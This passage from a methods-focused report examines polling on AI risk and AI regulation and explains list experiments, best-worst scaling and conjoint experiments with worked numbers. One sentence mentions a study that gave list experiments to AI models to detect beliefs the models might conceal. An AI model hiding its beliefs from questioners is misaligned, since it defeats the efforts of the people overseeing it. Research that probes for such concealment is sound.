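| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September | Size of the risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | Americans | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| The Argument, May–June | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |

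Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent might well be somewhat concerned and call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely, so the same person could count toward the first two figures and not the third. Politico's scale also included a much stronger answer, that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 17 percent of both Trump and Harris voters held this view.

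Asking the same question over several years avoids most of these problems. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026. Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. The share has hardly changed since then, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

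The overall level of concern can stay flat while concern within groups changes. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent.

### Jobs, misuse, children and data centers

"Worried about AI" covers several dangers, and the people who fear one of them may not support laws against another.

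Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 65 percent expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the country and 18 percent expected an increase. In March, Quinnipiac found that 70 percent expected fewer jobs. But people are less worried about their own work. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March, 41 percent of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

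Quinnipiac's September poll made people choose which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. The results are compatible, since a majority can worry about both dangers while fearing human misuse more. Quinnipiac's 33 percent is a useful check on the larger figures when estimating support for laws about loss of control.

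The closest evidence on children is about schooling. In March, Quinnipiac University reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in education.

Data centers attract the most concrete opposition. These three polls asked about building one in or near the respondent's community.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support or accept | Opposed among those who took a side |
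|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 1,330 adults | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June, in Volcovici and Lange | 4,531 adults | 57% | 14% | 80% |
| Emerson, July | 1,100 likely voters | 63% | 27% | 70% |

The share of respondents who were opposed was 14 points higher in Emerson's poll than in Annenberg's, but only 10 percent of Emerson's respondents were neutral, compared with 30 percent of Annenberg's. Among respondents who took a side, the same share was opposed in both polls.

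Emerson's earlier poll is better evidence of a rise. In December 2025, 42 percent opposed a local data center, 33 percent supported one, and the remaining quarter did neither. By July, opposition had grown by 21 points while support had fallen by only six, so most of the net gain in opposition came from people who had not taken a side. The trend may have continued. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports an August poll of 2,045 registered voters in which more than six in ten were strongly opposed.

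Opposition to data centers is an uncertain measure of concern about AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that people use data centers to express wider worries about AI, because residents can block a building permit but not a new model. The same article reports that 77 percent of people worry about higher electricity rates, which could explain opposition without any worry about AI. Polling described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that expectations about local quality of life shaped support for data centers more than any other single factor. Some opponents surely worry about AI itself, but these polls do not justify counting all of them as worried about AI risk. Ballot measures on data centers test the strength of this opposition better than polls can, but they do not show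 the reasons for it.

### Whether support for regulation survives a harder question

Very large majorities support regulating AI when polls ask about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 percent said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC in October that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Groups that campaign for regulation publish similar results, but the majority is not an artifact of their polling, since Quinnipiac and AP-NORC find it too.

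A tougher question would mention a downside. Quinnipiac did this when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent were in favour while 9 percent were opposed. However, 64 percent of AP-NORC's respondents thought AI was developing too fast. People who hold that view see slower development as a benefit, so Quinnipiac's question offered them two things they wanted. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a better question, which asked people to choose between slow, careful development with delayed breakthroughs and fast development with mistakes along the way, and 77 percent preferred the slower course.

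None of these questions measure how many dollars people would pay for regulation. Politico asked people who were open to having a data center nearby how much extra they would pay on their energy bills. Politico's *What do people know about data centers?* puts the limit for most of them between $10 and $25 a month. Support for AI safety rules might also shrink if people expected to pay for them, perhaps through higher software prices.

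Support for the strictest measures falls when people can choose a milder one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. A year later, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. The wordings differ, but many people who would accept a pause would probably prefer another option.

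Offering a compromise can also raise support for regulation, because people who haven't thought much about a subject often find a moderate option appealing. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. But they also chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered, so the appeal of a moderate option can't explain the whole result.

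Competition with China is the main political argument against slowing down. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten chose the careful approach. Those voters could still assume that the United States could be careful and stay ahead. A poll cited by Hashim and colleagues in September 2026 ruled out that assumption by asking about slowing AI "even if that means China gets ahead of us", and 60 percent still agreed. Different pollsters asked these questions nine months apart, so the 20-point difference is only a rough measure of how much support falls when the question says China would get ahead.

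An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people for their views before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share favouring policies for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while half still preferred limits. One argument in a survey can therefore move about one person in seven. A well-funded campaign would repeat the argument for months, although its opponents would respond.

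A "no opinion" option would probably not eliminate the majority in favour of safety standards. Suppose a third of Quinnipiac's respondents had no real opinion, as with Bishop's fictitious law, and all of them had said they were in favour. Removing them would reduce support from 86 to 53 percent of the sample, against 9 percent opposed. This is close to a worst case, and supporters would still outnumber opponents by almost six to one.

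### Who supports regulation

Two studies have examined which people support regulation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, which is a map of how the answers to some questions depend on the answers to others. To rank the predictors, they calculated for each one

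$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is support for legal requirements on AI and $X_i$ is a predictor, such as age. The numerator measures how much average support differs between groups, and the denominator measures how much support varies overall. A value of 1 would mean that knowing someone's group is enough to predict their answer exactly.

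The strongest predictor was people's view of the European Union's planned AI rules, with a published value of 32.9 percent. Voting intention was second at 13.4 percent, followed by having recently seen AI in the media at 12.3 percent. Interest in AI scored 0.5 percent.

These values look too high. Support was 93.4 percent among people who thought the EU rules were not strict enough, 92.2 percent among those who found them appropriate, 87.6 percent among those who didn't know and 72.9 percent among those who found them too strict. Only about 11 percent of people found them too strict. With these figures, the formula gives about 4.5 percent, not 32.9. The value for media exposure shrinks by a similar factor, to about 1.7 percent. The ranking may well be right, but none of the predictors separates supporters from opponents very well.

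Ninety percent of the sample wanted legal requirements, which left little variation to explain. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 48 percent thought the EU rules too weak, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. But if we follow this difference through the network, support for having any legal requirements rises only from about 88 to 91 percent. Asking how strict the rules should be therefore reveals much more about the effect of fear than asking whether there should be rules.

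Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They first asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, may have raised both averages.

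Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and among those who knew more about it. It also rose with age, education and income. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. In the German study, by contrast, support was 94 percent among people intending to vote for the left and 88 percent among those intending to vote for the right. The German study measured politics by party and the other study by opinions on matters such as income equality, so both results could be right.

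Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between pairs of regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This figure understates the preference because the two proposals in a pair often had the same aim. When the aims differed, an estimated 60 percent chose safety. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the nearly unanimous support for safety when questions mention nothing else. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

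Neither study included personal importance among its predictors, so neither can show whether it improves prediction beyond perceived risk. The closest substitute in the German data, interest in AI, predicted almost nothing, but being interested in a technology is different from caring about a policy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them badly had a stronger preference for safety, but they analysed this expectation separately from perceived risk, so the two may overlap.

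How much voters care about AI may well add little to a forecast of whether they support regulating it, but it may still help predict what they do. Knowing that Owen cares more than Marta would help predict his actions, though it would not change the forecast of his opinion.

### What prompted answers can show

Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rises with knowledge of it. In the German study, support was 92 percent among people who had recently come across AI in the media and 82 percent among those who had not. These findings are evidence against some sceptics' stronger claim that prompted answers are worthless, because if most of the answers were invented, support should be highest among people who know least about AI.

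Careless answering does not explain the preference for safety. One question in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey contained a hidden instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and about 39 percent of people missed it. People also tended to favour the proposal shown first, which won 56 percent of the time. Yet those who followed the instruction had slightly stronger preferences than the full sample, so inattentive answers apparently added noise rather than producing the result.

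Prompted questions may also show what the public would accept if AI became a major issue. The political scientist V. O. Key called this latent opinion, meaning views that have little effect until an event or a campaign activates them. A politician who backs safety standards today may gain few votes, since few people choose a candidate based on AI. But the politician has little reason to fear a backlash, since only 9 percent oppose the standards, and a disaster could quickly make the support of the other 86 percent affect how they vote.

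Polling on data centers shows the risk of relying too heavily on early support for AI regulation. According to Brookings, a Heatmap poll in September 2025 found 44 percent in favour of building data centers and 42 percent against. Within a year, as electricity bills rose and local disputes spread, three-quarters of voters in Heatmap's August poll said they would oppose one nearby. The early poll was a poor guide to what people would think once the issue affected them. Support for AI safety standards is far more lopsided, so overturning it would take a much larger shift, but people have yet to hear a sustained campaign against those standards.

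### Which repairs work

The best-supported fix for agreement bias is to replace "do you agree?" with a choice between two opposing statements. Respondents cannot agree with both, and Schuman and Presser's experiments show why that matters. Balanced background information is also sensible. Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each topic with descriptions of its benefits and risks that were similar in length, but they did not test an unbalanced introduction, so their study cannot show how much the balance changed the answers.

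In an importance follow-up, pollsters ask people how much an issue matters to them after they give an opinion on it. This adds only one question, but Niemi and Bartels and later researchers disagree about whether the answers identify the opinions that affect votes. Pollsters who use a follow-up should ask it about several issues so that they can compare the scores.

Repeat interviews with the same people give the most direct evidence about non-attitudes, and Converse's work depended on them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the same AI questions from two surveys, one in February and March and one in June and July. Comparing the totals shows whether overall opinion changed, but not whether individuals kept their opinions.

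Suppose 52 percent say they are more concerned than excited in each survey. The published totals would be the same whether 50 percent or 85 percent of people gave the same answer both times. If everyone answered at random, with a 52 percent chance of saying they are more concerned, about 50 percent would give the same answer twice, because 0.52² + 0.48² ≈ 0.50. If 85 percent did, most of them would have to hold a real opinion.

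## List experiments for opinions people may hide

Repeat interviews can show whether people hold a stable opinion, but people with firm opinions may still misreport them. *Sensitivity bias* is the error caused when people misreport opinions they think others would judge. A list experiment estimates how many people hold such an opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) reports that researchers have used the method to study racial prejudice, corruption and support for militant groups.

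### How two averages give a percentage

Suppose a pollster suspects that people are embarrassed to say they expect AI to wipe out humanity. She splits 2,000 people at random into two halves and shows the control half four harmless statements:

- I shop online at least once a week.
- I follow a sports team.
- I have worked from home this year.
- I would ban phones in classrooms.

The treatment half sees the same four statements and a fifth, "I expect AI to wipe out humanity". Everyone says how many of the statements are true for them, but not which ones. Here are some invented results.

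| Number of true statements | Control half | Treatment half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 28 |
| 1 | 220 | 143 |
| 2 | 390 | 313 |
| 3 | 260 | 319 |
| 4 | 80 | 161 |
| 5 | Not possible | 36 |
| Average | 2.10 | 2.55 |

Because the pollster split the sample at random, the four harmless statements should be true about equally often in both halves. The fifth statement must then account for the difference between the averages:

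$$\hat\pi = \bar Y_{\text{treatment}} - \bar Y_{\text{control}} = 2.55 - 2.10 = 0.45$$

An estimated 45 percent of people expect AI to wipe out humanity. A person who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether they expect this, since any three of the five statements could be true for them.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates list experiments with a survey on vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. Respondents reported only how many items on a list applied to them. The control group's list had four ordinary campaign experiences, such as seeing posters or meeting a politician. One treatment group's list added receiving money from a party or politician, and another's added voting for someone because of such money. The control group reported an average of 1.73 items, and the treatment groups reported 1.93 and 1.96. From the differences, an estimated 20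 percent of respondents received money and 23 percent let it decide their vote.

The estimate of how many people received money was close to what people said when asked directly. The estimate of how many were influenced by it was clearly higher than the direct answers, which suggests that people were more ashamed of selling their vote than of being offered money. The two estimates can't both be exactly right, because the second is higher than the first and nobody can sell a vote without being paid. But each has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is easily enough to explain the contradiction.

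### The price in precision

With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets of counts, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.088$$

or about 9 points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points. To get the list experiment down to 2 points, the pollster would need roughly 38,000 people. Only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and everyone's answers to the harmless ones add noise.

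Using typical values from past studies, Blair and colleagues estimate that a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question. A direct question can therefore be closer to the truth even when it is biased. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is the better choice only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points, or 3.9 points with 2,000 people. A study with 1,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting misreporting only if the bias exceeded 16 points.

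Pollsters can recover some of the lost precision with a double list experiment, in which everyone sees two lists and the sensitive statement appears at random on one of them, so the whole sample responds to it. This roughly halves the variance and would cut the margin in the example from 9 points to 6. Peter Aronow and colleagues, in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013), recommend asking a direct question too. The noisy list estimate then has to cover only the people who don't openly admit to the opinion. Blair and colleagues report that adding the direct question reduced the variance by 12 to 50 percent.

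### Assumptions and how to test them

The subtraction works only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change people's answers to the other statements. If it does, the experiment has a *design effect*. For example, someone who has just read about human extinction might find a ban on phones in classrooms too trivial to agree with.

Blair and Imai's test for design effects looks for signs that adding a fifth statement changed people's answers to the other four. If it didn't, the fifth statement can only raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged. In the table above, 660 people in the control half answered "two" or lower, and 270 answered "one" or lower. Apart from chance, the number in the treatment half who answered "two" or lower should fall between those figures, and it does, at 484. Blair and colleagues were able to apply the test to 166 past experiments, and 160 passed. That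 is encouraging, although researchers may not have published the experiments that went wrong.

The second assumption, *no liars*, is that people count the sensitive statement honestly. The list alone can't show whether they do. If the pollster also asks directly, the list estimate should be close to 100 percent among people who openly say they expect AI to wipe out humanity.

People are most tempted to lie when their count would reveal their opinion. In the example, the 36 people who answered "five" revealed that they expect extinction. If they had all said "four" to protect themselves, the estimate would have dropped from 45 to about 41 percent. This distortion is called a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* can occur when hardly anyone agrees with the harmless statements, because an answer of "one" then suggests that the person agrees with the sensitive statement. Pollsters check for both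 effects by counting how many people in the control half give the lowest and highest possible answers. They can reduce these effects by including one statement that most people agree with, one that most people reject, and pairs of statements that are rarely both true of the same person.

Careless answers distort the estimate most when an opinion is rare. People who pick a number at random give 2 on average with four statements and 2.5 with five, the same difference as if half of them held the opinion. Suppose a tenth of respondents answer this way. If 45 percent of the others hold the opinion, the estimate is 45.5 percent, which is a harmless error. If only 1 percent do, the estimate is 5.9 percent, and careless answers account for most of it. People who give the same number whichever list they see pull the estimate towards zero instead.

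People can easily misunderstand the task in a list experiment, as a pilot survey for *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) found. To check attention, Newton gave students six statements and asked how many were true. Only the fifth, about being a living human, was true, so the right answer was "one", but many students entered "five". For the main survey, he labelled the statements with letters instead of numbers and added an example.

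### Thirty years of results

Blair and colleagues compared direct answers with list estimates in 264 experiments from 1984 to 2017 where researchers had expected misreporting. A negative figure in the table means that fewer people admitted to something when asked directly than the list experiment estimated.

| Subject | Expected error in direct answers | Average direct answer minus list estimate (95% interval) | Experiments |
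|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too low | −8 points (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Too low | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too high | +14 (7 to 21) | 21 |
| Voting in elections | Too high | +7 (−1 to 14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too low | +4 (−2 to 9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | −1 (−7 to 4) | 12 |

The clearest differences between list experiments and direct questions were on subjects where the wrong answer could bring punishment. The researchers were surprised to find almost no sign that people hid their prejudices. They judged that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

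These comparisons assume that the list estimate is right, and few studies have tested that assumption. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, found only two that checked the answers against individual records, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, 85 percent of the evaders denied it when asked directly, so there was plenty of misreporting to correct. But the list produced a false positive rate of about 18 percent, compared with 5 percent for the direct question, apparently because the task confused people. In the other, on voting, some people seem to have given a plausible number without really counting. Two studies are too few to condemn the method, but a list estimate higher than the direct one isn't necessarily more accurate.

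### Whether people hide opinions about AI risk

Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias requires four conditions. The respondent must have some person or organisation in mind, believe that this person or organisation could learn the answer, believe that they prefer a particular answer, and expect some bad consequence from giving a different one.

If Marta worries about AI and a pollster interviews her by telephone, the pollster hears her answer, so the first two conditions may hold. But she probably doesn't know what the pollster thinks about AI, and at worst she would be briefly embarrassed. If she takes the survey online, there is no interviewer. An employee of an AI company who suspects that the employer could see the answers would have more to lose.

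It isn't clear which way a bias would run. People might hide a fear of extinction because it sounds like science fiction, though they probably fear ridicule less now that most Americans call the risk at least moderate. They might also exaggerate their worry to seem informed or responsible. If a tenth of the sample hid their fear and another tenth feigned it, the errors would cancel out. The direct question and the list would give the same estimate, and the pollster would wrongly conclude that everyone had been honest.

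A cheaper test is to assign people at random to answer online or by telephone, then compare their answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026) has separate wording for the two modes, but comparing those groups would be misleading because people who answer by telephone may differ in other ways, such as age. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned the survey mode after a local election. On the telephone, 4.2 percent falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 percent online. If a civic duty as widely accepted as voting produces a gap of only 1.4 points, the gap for AI risk may well be small too.

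Even a large bias would leave a majority concerned. If people exaggerated their worry by 14 points, as much as they exaggerate support for authoritarian regimes, the share concerned about human survival in Quinnipiac's poll would fall from 73 percent to 59 percent.

### List experiments about AI

No published list experiment appears to have measured what people think about AI risk. The experiments on people are about AI use, mainly for cheating at university. *Hidden Topics* (2026) gave the lists to AI models instead, to look for beliefs that the models might conceal.

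Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 students at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. Asked directly, 9.6 percent said they had used ChatGPT to cheat, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 23.7 percent. The two methods gave similar estimates for the intention to cheat in future, at 22.5 percent when asked directly and 21.6 percent by list. It makes sense that students would hide past cheating more than an intention to cheat, because the university can expel repeat offenders but can hardly punish students for what they intend to do.

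The study also shows that dividing a noisy estimate among subgroups can produce impossible results. The list experiment's estimate of cheating was about 33 percent among women in their later years of study. The reported gap between them and newer female students was 43 points, which implies that about minus 10 percent of the newer students had cheated.

Newton repeated the exercise with British undergraduates in August 2024. When asked directly, 8.9 percent said they had cheated using AI. The list estimate was 21.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 35 percent. Another 9.4 percent said directly that they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating. The list didn't offer that answer. If these students counted the statement about cheating as true, most of the gap between the two estimates disappears.

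| Study | What students reported | Direct | List | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto, Vietnam | Had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 14 points (0 to 28) |
| Nguyen and Goto, Vietnam | Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | −1 (−15 to 13) |
| Newton, UK | Had cheated with AI in the past year | 8.9% | 21.9% | 13 (0 to 26) |

Another team has registered a plan for a similar study in the Philippines. The plan, *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students* (Bazer, 2025), calls for 600 students. With 300 in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error would be about 16 points, so the study could miss a gap as large as those in Vietnam and Britain.

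In the anonymous survey for *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of students admitted cheating when asked directly. Only one of 15 students invited to an interview accepted, which fits the idea that people are less comfortable with an interviewer than with a form, though some may have been busy.

Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tried a simpler indirect method in *Underreporting of AI use*, asking 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60 percent said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. The researchers also suggested that students may overestimate their peers' use because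 AI is so visible on campus, according to The Hechinger Report.

Together these studies make it likely that some students conceal their use of AI. They provide little evidence about whether people hide their opinions on AI risk, because a student who admits to cheating can fail a course, while people face no such penalty for worrying about extinction.

### A list item about voting on AI

A list experiment can correct misreporting, but it cannot measure accessibility, because the fifth statement brings up AI just as a direct question does. It cannot measure issue weight either, since Owen, who votes on AI, and Marta, who votes on prices, would both include a statement about being worried in their counts. It also doesn't filter out non-attitudes, because it assumes that each person has a true opinion to conceal.

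The most useful version for studying salience would replace the statement about worry with one about voting, such as "AI is the issue that will decide my vote this year". This would test whether many people vote on AI but are too embarrassed to tell a pollster. In the national Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers as their deciding issue. If the true share were 5 percent, more than nine in ten of the people whose vote AI decides would have to be hiding it, a higher rate of denial than among Uganda's tax evaders. That seems very unlikely, and an experiment with 2,000 people could rule out a larger hidden group. If its estimate were zero, the true share would probably be below 9 percent.

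The experiment could not measure the share itself if it is near 1 percent. Estimating it to within half a percentage point would take about 615,000 people, or half as many with a double list. Careless answers would be just as serious a problem, because the estimate would double from 1 to 2 percent if one person in fifty picked a number at random.

Like any question about a person's own vote, the item would also depend on people explaining their choices correctly. The pollster does not learn which individuals agreed with the statement, so she cannot check after the election whether they voted or donated differently from everyone else.

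## Experiments that force a choice between issues or candidates

Pollsters can measure how much AI matters to people compared with prices or health care by making them choose between issues, or between invented candidates who disagree about those issues. A list experiment cannot make this comparison.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, a pollster shows people a few issues at a time and asks which matters most to them and which matters least. Suppose the issues are prices, health care, immigration and AI. There are four possible sets of three, and a respondent named Marta sees all of them.

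| Marta sees | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, health care, immigration | Prices | Immigration |
| Prices, health care, AI | Prices | AI |
| Prices, immigration, AI | Prices | Immigration |
| Health care, immigration, AI | Health care | Immigration |

To score an issue, the pollster takes the number of times Marta called it most important, subtracts the number of times she called it least important, and divides by the number of times she saw it. Prices score 3/3 = 1, health care 1/3 ≈ 0.33, AI −1/3 ≈ −0.33 and immigration −3/3 = −1. Owen puts AI first, then prices, health care and immigration, so his score for AI is 1.

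On a concern scale, Marta could rate all four issues at 9. In a forced choice, an issue can gain only if another loses, and each person's scores add up to zero. The drawback is that the scores are purely relative, so someone who cares deeply about all four issues could make the same choices as someone who cares about none.

Average scores also hide issue publics. Among 99 people like Marta and one like Owen, AI would score −0.32, compared with −0.33 if all 100 were like Marta. Yet that one person in a hundred could decide a close election. If everyone like Marta moved AI from third place to second, its score would rise to about 0.33, even if they all still voted on prices.

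With a longer list, nobody can judge every set. Thirty-nine issues can form 9,139 sets of three, so a pollster would show each person a small random selection of sets and combine the answers.

### Where AI ranks among 39 issues

AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests how messages affect support for Democrats. AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. It ranked above guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Hashim and colleagues reported that, according to David Shor, who leads the firm, AI was 22nd by September and "approximately tied" with crime.

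The deck and the September report don't explain whether Blue Rose used best-worst scaling or another method to turn people's answers into ranks, and they don't give the scores behind the ranks. As with the Times/Siena ranking, close scores or a different grouping of issues could move AI several places. AI started low and rose twice, so the direction is still informative, but the size of the rise is hard to judge.

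Crime came out clearly ahead of AI on a different question. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 8 percent of 1,004 voters chose crime from a list as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, and 4 percent chose AI. Opinion may have changed between July and September, but the difference in question format could also explain the gap. Puck's question counts only people who put an issue in their top two, while a ranking built from comparisons between issues would also count someone who puts AI tenth and crime twentieth. AI could therefore match crime in such a ranking even if fewer people consider it a top priority.

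### How a conjoint experiment works

Best-worst scaling still relies on people to report what matters to them. In a conjoint experiment, people instead choose which of two invented candidates they would vote for. The candidates' features vary at random, so researchers can estimate from many such choices how much each feature matters.

Suppose a pollster shows 1,000 people one pair each. For every candidate, the computer picks a party, a position on taxes and a position on safety tests for AI. Of the 2,000 candidates, 1,000 support the tests and 1,000 oppose them. People choose 560 of the supporters and 440 of the opponents. The *average marginal component effect*, or average effect for short, is the difference in the chance of being chosen:

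$$\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid\text{supports tests}) - \Pr(\text{chosen}\mid\text{opposes tests}) = 0.56 - 0.44 = 0.12$$

Supporting the tests raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, averaged over all the parties and tax positions the two candidates might have. Because the computer assigned positions at random, candidates who supported the tests were no more likely to belong to the popular party than those who opposed them.

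As in Lundgren and Tallberg's study of regulation, the average effect understates the preference because both candidates take the same position in about half the pairs. When the candidates differ, the supporter wins 62 percent of the time.

Conjoint experiments need far fewer people than list experiments. If 1,000 people each judged five pairs, the margin of error for a position with two options would be about 2 points, or slightly more because each person's answers are related. That is precise enough to detect an effect much smaller than the one in the example.

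### Why the average can point the wrong way

The average effect combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters want safety tests but care more about cutting the tax on groceries. The other 40 oppose the tests so strongly that they vote on that issue alone whenever the candidates disagree about it. When one candidate supports the tests and the other opposes them, there are four possible contests.

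| Supporter of the tests | Opponent of the tests | Votes for the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Would cut the tax | Would cut the tax | 60 |
| Would keep the tax | Would keep the tax | 60 |
| Would cut the tax | Would keep the tax | 60 |
| Would keep the tax | Would cut the tax | 0 |

The supporter wins three of the four contests but averages only 45 votes, because all 60 voters like Marta vote for the opponent in the last one. When the pollster also includes the pairs in which both candidates agree on the tests, supporting the tests lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen by 5 points. A campaign could misread this as proof that the public opposes safety tests, even though 60 percent want them.

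Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) made this criticism in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showing that the average effect can point in the opposite direction from what the majority wants. Other political scientists reply that the average effect is useful because it measures how a position changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. Both are right about the example, where supporting the tests loses a candidate votes on average even though most voters want them. A researcher studying salience has good reason to include intensity, because people who care more are harder to win back on other issues. But the average effect should not be reported as a measure of what most people want.

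The result also depends on which candidates the computer creates, as de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai point out. If every candidate promised to cut the grocery tax, only the first row of the table would remain. The average effect of supporting the tests would change from −5 points to +10 without any voter changing their mind. An experiment can therefore be a poor guide to real elections if its candidates hold combinations of positions that real candidates rarely hold.

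An average of zero is even harder to interpret. If half of voters wanted the tests, half opposed them and nobody cared about anything else, AI would decide every vote. But the average effect of a candidate's position on the tests would be zero, because the two groups would cancel out.

### Measuring issue weight from choices

One solution is to ask people for their own positions and then measure how much support a candidate loses by disagreeing with them, whichever side they are on. *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, 2019) did this for 34 issues with 6,070 British respondents in January 2018.

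Each issue, such as the death penalty or relations with the European Union, had five possible positions, ranging from one end of the debate to the other. Each person gave a position on seven randomly chosen issues and then chose between two candidates three times. The computer gave both candidates random positions on the same three of those seven issues, so the two sometimes agreed. People could also answer "not sure".

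The researchers used these choices to place the five positions on each issue along a line. The more heavily people penalised candidates for disagreeing with them, the further apart the positions were. This distance corresponds to issue weight. The researchers then combined it with how many people held each position:

$$\chi_j = \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \pi_{jk}\,\pi_{jk'}\,|\psi_{jk}-\psi_{jk'}|$$

Here $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of people who hold position $k$ on issue $j$, and $\psi_{jk}$ is where that position lies on the line. The result, $\chi_j$, is the average penalty a randomly chosen person would impose on a candidate who shared another randomly chosen person's view.

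| Issue | Importance score | Rank of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 0.85 | 1 |
| Relationship with the EU | 0.84 | 2 |
| Nuclear forces | 0.75 | 3 |
| Net migration | 0.71 | 4 |
| Public or private health service | 0.41 | 23 |
| International trade | 0.30 | 34 |

Europe's high score was unsurprising during the Brexit negotiations. The death penalty's high score is more surprising, because Britain had abolished it for murder in 1969 and the main parties did not campaign on it. When the same people had named the most important issue in their own words about six months earlier, 31 percent said Europe, 13 percent terrorism, 7 percent immigration, 6 percent health and 4 percent the economy in general. The death penalty was not among the leading answers. Terrorism probably ranked so high because Britain had suffered three attacks in the previous four months.

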